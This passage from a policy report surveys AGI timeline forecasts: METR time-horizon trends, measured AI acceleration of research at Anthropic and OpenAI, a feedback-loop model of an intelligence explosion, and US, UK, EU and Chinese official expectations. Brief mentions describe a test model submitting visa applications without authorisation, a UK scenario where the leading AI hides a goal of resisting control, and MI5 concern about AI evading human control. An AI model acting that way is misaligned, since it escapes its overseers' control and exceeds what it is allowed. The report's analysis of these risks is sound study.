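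The 80% column is a rough estimate based on another model's results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The table assumes that Opus 4.6 has the same gap, a ratio of almost eleven to one, or 3.4 doublings. Anthropic says the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, so a stricter requirement should delay the milestone without changing the rate of progress. The 50% column may be the relevant one for work that a computer can check and the model can retry, but few people would accept a 50% success rate for a month of unsupervised accounting.

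The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to its new suite in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The old and new trends also cover slightly different sets of models. With the old figure, the 50% milestone would come in October 2027 instead of June. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had reported that the results were not especially sensitive to the choice of tasks, although another set of software tasks gave a doubling time of under three months. The suite consists mostly of software work, with clearer instructions than most jobs provide.

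In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the care with which METR collected its problems but thinks it is wrong to measure their difficulty by how long they take people. A task that takes a person hours can be easy for a machine, and the reverse. He is right that nothing guarantees a match, though METR did find that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The measure is therefore useful within METR's suite but a much weaker guide to other kinds of work. Second Thoughts argues that the original study did not show, as many readers supposed, that AGI was five years away.

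The starting point of the extrapolation is also uncertain. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that 12 hours is close to the most METR can measure, because longer tasks are expensive to build and validate. With few tasks near the top of the range, a handful of successes can change the estimate a lot. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 6 or 24 hours rather than 12, every date in the table moves by one doubling, or three to seven months. Newer models don't provide a firmer starting point, since METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

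The rate could rise or fall. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay on the January update, argues that the fast doubling since 2024 depends on developers spending a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. That share cannot keep growing as quickly once it is large, so the essay predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. But if AI speeds up AI research enough, progress could be faster than even the 89-day trend.

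### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure inside their own companies

The most widely quoted evidence that AI speeds up AI research concerns code output. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Reviewing the code has also become a bottleneck.

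Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Other measures come closer to research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the result does not mean that Anthropic now trains its own models 52 times faster. The large improvement from one model to the next is better evidence.

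In another test, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

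Choosing what to do next is the part of research that is hardest to measure and that a self-improving system would most need. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time, so a researcher who always took Claude's advice might well do worse overall. These results are evidence that the models' judgement is improving but still falls well short of a good researcher's.

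OpenAI gives similar evidence. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher's daily model use would have cost an outside customer more than $600. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they had much more compute. Agents did very little high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, so the 3.1 figure shows how much OpenAI relies on agents but not how much faster its research goes.

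METR ran a controlled experiment with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools but could not get a reliable result, because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Their refusal suggests that they find the tools valuable. It also means the sample excludes the people AI probably helps most, so the new trial likely underestimates how much AI helps.

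Surveys probably err in the opposite direction, by overstating the time AI saves. In its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) warned that people count time saved on tasks they would never otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that sharply reduced a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on it, so Anthropic gained the value of the fixes but did not save four years of an engineer's time.

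However, official company documents do not always give high estimates. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Staff polls may overstate how much AI helps while risk reports understate it, so applying one standard discount to everything a company publishes about itself would be a mistake.

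### METR's estimate from Anthropic's data

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on training and compute, saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. They compared how quickly Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own version of the ECI since October 2025 with the rate before, rather than adding up the time that individuals save. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

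Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about that share. By those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

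In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Even if AI did speed up some tasks that much, the overall gain could be far smaller. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times faster and did nothing for the rest, the whole process would go about 1.7 times faster.

Anthropic's own published estimates were lower than METR's. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks that without the unreleased models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that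 the pace was otherwise unchanged. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had earlier suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain such a jump. METR's finding on compute counts against that explanation, but outsiders cannot properly check the finding.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might also help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know by how much. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk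 report from August had understated the acceleration. METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

METR lists several reasons why the 1.9 figure could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be improving faster than AI research as a whole. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The figure could also soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

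The report is still the best public evidence on the question, because METR measured how fast the models improve rather than how busy or productive people feel. It covers only Anthropic, so a doubling of pace there doesn't show that OpenAI or Google DeepMind has sped up by the same amount.

### When faster research sustains itself

After an acceleration of this size, progress might settle at twice its old speed, or each improvement might bring the next one sooner. The second possibility is the basis of the feedback argument for an intelligence explosion, in which researchers find more efficient algorithms, the algorithms produce more capable models, and the models help researchers find further algorithms. But ideas tend to become harder to find once people have found the easy ones, which works against this feedback.

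Cunningham and colleagues work out when the feedback wins. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the algorithms, $\dot A$ the rate at which researchers improve them, and $C$ the capability of the models. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ when $X$ rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself, without any more people or chips, if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

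The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In most industries it is well below one, because discoveries get harder. The second term is the AI feedback loop, which is the improvement in models from better algorithms multiplied by the speedup in the search for algorithms from better models. If the two terms add up to less than one, the growth rate of $A$ falls over time unless the company keeps adding researchers or compute. If they add up to more than one, the growth rate rises as the algorithms improve. Fully automating AI research would therefore not be enough to cause an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

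To put numbers in, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that are easier to estimate:

$$\underbrace{\frac{g_A}{g_R}}_{\approx 1}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times\underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\approx 6.5}>1$$

The first quantity is the ratio of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ($g_A$) to that of research effort ($g_R$). Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about one. The third quantity is the 6.5 ECI points from the compute trend. The second is how much effective research effort rises when a model gains one ECI point. Its value is unknown, but it has to be more than about 15%.

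They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. This assumes that AI did nothing for Anthropic's engineers in February 2025 and made them four times as productive once models had gained 16 points, which works out to about 9% per point ($4^{1/16}\approx 1.09$). They think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably lower. At 9%, the loop had a bit more than half the strength it needed, although it seems to be getting stronger.

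The conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. One estimate in the same paper puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If AI had only doubled engineers' productivity, the estimate would fall to about 4%, below even the lower threshold. Companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models.

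METR's figure of 1.9 also doesn't establish that the acceleration sustains itself. A company can double its pace while the feedback loop is still below the threshold, because better models still help and the company is adding people and chips at the same time. Researchers would have to see the pace keep rising after accounting for the added people and chips, and about a year of faster growth is too little to tell.

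Even a feedback loop above the threshold may not stay there. Suppose AI is good at optimising the low-level code that runs on chips, and this code already reaches half its maximum efficiency. AI could then at most double the code's speed. Progress would speed up, then slow until AI could improve some other part of the process. Experiments also need compute, and some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a laboratory with excellent AI researchers could still have to wait for chips. Higher revenue can pay for more chips, which adds a second feedback loop, though a slower one because data centres take time to build.

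AI models might also improve mainly at the work that speeds up their own development. Code optimisation is easy to check automatically, as are much of mathematics and software engineering, but running a hospital or negotiating a treaty is not. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked work is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy, although a narrow system might find methods that help more widely. Clark's forecast of an AI that builds its own successor could come true with the limited acceleration, but Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20% economic growth would need the broader one.

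## What does the United States government expect?

The United States government has no official forecast of when AGI will arrive or how large its effects will be. Presidents, advisers, commissions and Congress have described AI's future in different terms, and some contradict one another. The government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", adds to the confusion.

### Two documents from 2024

In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. The memorandum gave no date for AGI and said that nobody could predict technological change with certainty, but that the drivers of recent progress "show little sign of abating". It listed better algorithms, more efficient hardware, rising investment and larger training datasets, which are much the same trends that developers extrapolate. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered a planning assumption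 rather than a forecast when he said the government had to prepare for the whole range of paths AI might take.

The following month, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The government would have given AI and data-centre companies multi-year contracts, and the Pentagon would have given the project top priority for supplies. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second requirement is far harder to meet, and many forecasters would call such a system superintelligence. The commission gave no date for AGI. Its recommendation is evidence only of an advisory body's views, and neither Biden nor Trump launched a programme on those terms.

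### The Trump administration in 2025

Trump's first AI order of his second term, in January 2025, was meant to "enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science programme. In July the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which lists nearly a hundred federal actions. Its introduction says AI could bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but gives no date.

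The plan is more specific about risks. It warns that the most powerful models may soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, and it acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It also calls for the Labor Department to prepare scenarios for several levels of AI impact, perhaps because nobody in government knows which level to expect. Vice President JD Vance sounded surer in February, when he told a summit in Paris that AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them.

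David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the administration's most detailed argument about the pace of progress. In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said these narratives predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening, with the leading models scoring similarly on benchmarks, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models developing different strengths. People still had to set the models' goals, give them context and check their work, so he thought predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI itself. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that events had effectively disproved the idea that AGI was imminent.

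Sacks had good evidence that no company was in a fast takeoff in August 2025. But most of the people he was criticising did not expect one until AI could do most AI research, which *AI 2027* forecast for 2027. Companies could also have similar benchmark scores if they were all speeding up together. Sacks did add that the race was dynamic and the situation could change. METR later found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which counts somewhat against him, though it falls far short of one company leaving the others behind.

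Krishnan's conclusion is harder to defend. One disappointing release may justify moving a forecast back by a year or two, but it cannot show that AGI is far away.

In November 2025 Trump created the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that the order describes the United States as being in a "decisive race". Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The commission had made the same comparison a year earlier, but to argue that the government should help build AGI.

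The Energy Department, which runs the programme, aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. This ambitious target resembles part of Ord's threshold for transformative AI, and its deadline falls slightly before his median date of 2038. But the target does not mean that the department expects transformative AI by 2035. Officials have not settled how to measure scientific productivity, and if they chose a generous measure, they could declare success with much weaker AI.

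### "Bigger than the Industrial Revolution"

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump said many people believed AI could become bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he told reporters that "they're saying" it is bigger than the Industrial Revolution and far bigger than the internet, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. On 4 October he posted that "many say" it is bigger than both, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

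In all three cases Trump was repeating other people's opinions. He gave no date or probability and did not say what AI would have to do to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The statements are therefore weak evidence of what he expects, and even weaker evidence of what his agencies expect.

Trump is also selective about which opinions he repeats. At the UN he mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all", but some of the people who expect the largest benefits, including Amodei and Altman, also think it could go catastrophically wrong. They hold both views largely because they expect AI to become extremely powerful. Someone can consistently accept their view of the benefits and reject their view of the dangers, but needs to explain why such powerful systems would be easy to control, which Trump did not do.

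Trump also told the UN that whoever wins "SI" wins, and that the United States leads China "by a lot". This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's argument a year earlier that companies keep overtaking one another and none pulls away. If Sacks is right, it is unclear what winning would mean or why a lead would last. Sacks has described victory as the rest of the world using American chips and models, but Trump did not say whether he meant the same thing. By Sacks's definition, the race is for market share, and the United States could win it even if AGI never arrives.

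| Date | Speaker or body | Statement about AI's future | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Biden's memorandum | Models may keep becoming more powerful and general | Planning assumption |
| November 2024 | US-China commission | The United States should race to build AGI | Recommendation |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | AI could bring three revolutions at once | Possibility, no date |
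| August 2025 | Sacks | No fast takeoff is happening, and AGI is overhyped | Assessment of the present |
| November 2025 | Energy Department | AI doubles the productivity of American research within a decade | Target |
| September and October 2026 | Trump | Many say AI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution | Other people's opinion, no date |

### The order that renamed AI

In June 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". By September he objected to the word "artificial", which he told the UN makes the technology "sound fake".

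On 29 September, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

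The order's opening section claims that today's frontier systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that, as they improve, they increasingly represent a new era. The accompanying fact sheet goes a little further, claiming that the new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

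But the order's third section gives "Super Intelligence" the legal definition that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, which is unrelated to those claims. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Spam filters and programs that recommend films meet this definition. The lawyers on Mondaq interpret the order as changing federal terminology but not the scope of the law.

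The armed forces have applied the name in the same way. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) relays Marine Corps guidance of 23 October, under which "SI" covers the same technologies as before and the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use do not change. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office got a new logo and web address, but ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes, open solicitations and partnerships continued unchanged. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its mission is to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". He was describing an ambition, and did not say that the Pentagon has AI that far outperforms the best people.

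"Super Intelligence" can refer to ordinary work. The "Data and Super Intelligence Strategy" of Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and supplies equipment, covers data storage, staff training and shared software tools. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* quotes Demica Reeves, the command's data and super intelligence officer, as saying that "SI is applicable to anyone and everyone" and depends on how people use it in their everyday jobs. The accompanying plan is dated 1 September, four weeks before Trump signed the order, so the command probably wrote it about AI and changed the name afterwards.

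So the name does not contain a forecast, although Trump justified it partly with vague praise of current models. Taken literally, it would commit the US government to a stronger claim than the leading developers make, since even Altman's August forecast was only for AGI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term "more aspirational than accurate".

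The change makes official expectations harder to track. A count of the phrase "super intelligence" in federal documents would rise sharply after September 2026, even if no official had changed their mind about the technology.

Companies may soon have to use the term "super intelligence" too. In late November Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon" make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. The SEC could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. If the SEC succeeded, a company that told investors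 about its "super intelligence" products might only be following a rule, not making a forecast.

### The missing definition

The label could still gain a legal definition. Trump's order gave Michael Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology, 60 days to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities described in the opening section. Kratsios also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the current definition of AI.

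The deadline was 28 November. By early December there was no public sign that Kratsios had met it. He may have met it privately, since the order requires him to send the proposal to the President but does not require anyone to publish it.

The definition is hard to draft. To match the opening section, it would have to separate frontier systems from spam filters, perhaps by training compute or test performance. The government would then be making a claim about capability that outsiders could check, but much of what agencies now call "SI" would no longer count. Keeping the broad definition would avoid that problem but leave the name as meaningless as it is now. Whichever definition Kratsios prefers, only Congress can write it into statute, though Trump could change the one agencies use by issuing another order.

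### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the defence secretary and Sacks, the former AI adviser who called AGI overhyped.

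The Super Intelligence Force first met officially on 15 October, when it adopted a charter and started a 120-day countdown. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the time it has to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Ruberry, it must produce a report within that time on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government is responsible for. If the 120 days run from that meeting, the report is due on 12 February 2027.

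The Force also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Press accounts do not make clear whether the study will be part of the 120-day report. The advisers do not have to forecast how capable AI will become, but they can hardly assess its risks without assuming something about its future capabilities. If they state that assumption, the government will have something close to an official view of those capabilities for the first time under Trump.

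For now, the Force mostly deals with models that already exist. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Officials discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. They later met AI companies about carrying out the voluntary White House Accord, which developers signed in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies want the accord's independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

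This work is in some tension with Trump's speeches. He ridicules the idea that AI will escape human control, while his task force is asking companies to quickly report any unauthorised actions by their models. The two positions are compatible if officials expect such incidents to stay small, but the task force has not published a view on whether they will.

The Justice Department is mainly concerned with people who misuse AI. On 5 November it announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the founding memorandum on misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud. This focus is natural because prosecutors need someone to charge, and it does not imply that the department considers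 AI systems acting on their own harmless.

Clayton also oversees the agencies that write the government's annual threat assessment. In the March 2025 edition, published before he took office, they judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies were describing China's goal rather than forecasting what AI will be able to do by then, although people sometimes cite the date in arguments about when AGI will arrive.

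### A Pentagon committee with orders to plan for AGI

Congress has been more direct about AGI than the White House. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee.

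The committee must develop policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI. It must analyse the technologies that could lead to AGI over several time periods, including frontier models, AI agents and computer chips modelled on the brain. It must also study what rival countries are doing and how people would keep the ability to override such systems. This is close to the planning that Sarma and colleagues recommend. A legislator who thinks AGI is 30 years away could still have voted for it.

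The law does not specify which forecasts the committee must use, so its members could rely on developers' dates, surveys of researchers or the intelligence agencies' own work. These would lead to very different plans. If the members took seriously Clark's 60% chance of a self-building AI by the end of 2028, they would have to change budgets that the Pentagon is writing now, but they could leave most of those budgets alone if they preferred the 2047 date from the survey of AI researchers. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, about two weeks before the Force's.

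## What do other governments and international bodies expect?

Outside the United States, official bodies rarely give a date for AGI. The UK government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publish scenarios without probabilities. The European Union and China mostly set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI. Official publications do contain a few real forecasts, some of which are bolder than their cautious labels suggest.

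### The United Kingdom

The British government's fullest account of AI's future is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five ways the world could look in 2030. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, worked on the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. The report gives no likelihoods and opens with a warning that the scenarios are not a statement of policy. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants departments to use them as a shared baseline for long-term planning, so they are planning assumptions rather than forecasts.

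The method comes from GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team chose five important and very uncertain factors, such as capability and safety, and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds job losses as a sixth factor and scores every factor from 1 to 5.

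| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Economy and jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Minimal extra growth, job losses mostly in junior roles | Defences contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Modest extra growth, heavy layoffs in exposed sectors | Attackers outpace defenders, and some systems go rogue |
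| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Growth returns to early-2000s rates, unemployment stays stable | Mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Unemployment at recession levels, profits go abroad | Mostly secure, with serious misuse |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Growth like the post-war boom, unemployment above recession levels | The leading system hides its goal of resisting control |

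The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so the share of scenarios in which something happens is not an estimate of its probability. AI reaches the level of most people in three of the five, but that doesn't mean GO-Science gives this a 60% chance.

Even in the two slow scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, and progress slows only after 2028. GO-Science says its lowest capability score represents systems substantially better than today's, so its scenarios leave out a plateau, which the international assessments include. Its statement that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" is a forecast, even though GO-Science asks readers not to treat its findings as predictions.

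GO-Science defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. In the two middle scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030, so by this definition AGI arrives if progress continues. GO-Science does not draw that conclusion, and says instead that AGI could come before 2030 if current methods keep scaling, or significantly later if AI needs a fundamentally new design. It also advises policymakers not to fixate on the AGI threshold, since AI could transform society before reaching it.

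GO-Science's evidence on speed is a bit inconsistent. It cites METR's time horizons as rising from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means they doubled about every three months. In an annex, it uses the older rate of one doubling every seven months. Over four years, the faster rate gives 16 doublings and the slower one about 7. GO-Science says it did not extrapolate from any single benchmark, so the scenarios don't depend directly on either rate, but a department that wants to know which trajectory Britain is on will get different answers depending on which rate it uses.

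The economic effects in GO-Science's scenarios are modest compared with the AI capabilities. In Augmented Growth, the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. GO-Science compares Take-Off to Britain's post-war boom, when the economy grew at around 3% a year. Both rates are far below the 10 to 20% a year that Amodei thinks possible, though GO-Science says growth after Take-Off could reach unprecedented levels in the following decade.

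Take-Off is also the closest thing to an official British scenario for the early arrival of AGI. In this scenario, automated AI research produces systems that outperform experts from 2029. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls them, and Britain gets limited access several months later through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. By then the leading system runs critical infrastructure. GO-Science assumes in all its scenarios that the UK government does not intervene, so that departments can test their own policies against each one. This is a sensible way to find weak policies, but it doesn't address what ministers would do in 2029.

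The health department used the scenarios in a way that turned a possibility, high AI capability, into its baseline assumption. It set aside the two slow scenarios and tested its policies against the other three. It reasoned that the strategic question is how the health service should use advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. That may be the right way to prepare for disruption, but a hospital programme that relies on very capable AI should also have a plan in case the AI is less capable than expected.

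British ministers talk mostly about adoption. In DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), technology secretary Liz Kendall set the ambition of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. Britain could meet or miss that target whether or not AGI is developed.

The security services have said more about future dangers. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that his agency needed to examine possible risks from autonomous AI systems that evade human control. He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, and he gave no date. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%. Later that year Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which, as GO-Science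 notes, AI automated 80 to 90% of the work. The campaign came close to proving the forecast wrong but did not, because people were still involved.

### The European Union

In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission mentioned in passing that it expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap in capability towards AGI, but it gave no year. The plan's main response is to build more computing power, including up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Commission also wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

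Most of the EU's other targets would make sense even if AI stopped improving. The EU wants 75% of firms to use cloud computing, data analytics or AI by 2030. Eurostat, its statistics office, found that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In October 2025 the Commission published its Apply AI Strategy, which directs about €1 billion towards adoption in industry and public services. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails counts towards an adoption target as much as one that hands whole departments to AI agents, so these figures show almost nothing about how capable the Commission expects AI to become.

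The Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report looks further ahead. It considers the EU's resilience up to 2040 and treats AI as one disruptive force among many, along with climate change and threats to security. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have based its plans on this. The long-term budget it proposed two months later, for 2028 to 2034, would still give the largest share to farming and regional development.

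The EU therefore cites the prospect of human-level AI as a reason for its policy on large-scale computing, but that prospect has little visible influence on the rest of EU policy. The Commission worries more consistently about Europe depending on American and Chinese technology, which could happen with or without AGI.

### China

China's central government has set dated targets for AI adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which direct officials to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It also wants China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. It is unclear what would count towards the 70%. If a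 phone with a built-in assistant counts, much of the increase could come from people replacing their old phones.

The National People's Congress adopted China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. The Communist Party's Central Committee had set the plan's direction the previous October, calling for the full implementation of AI Plus and for China to lead in the industrial application of AI. In 2017, the State Council had also set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China could meet all of these targets without anyone building AGI.

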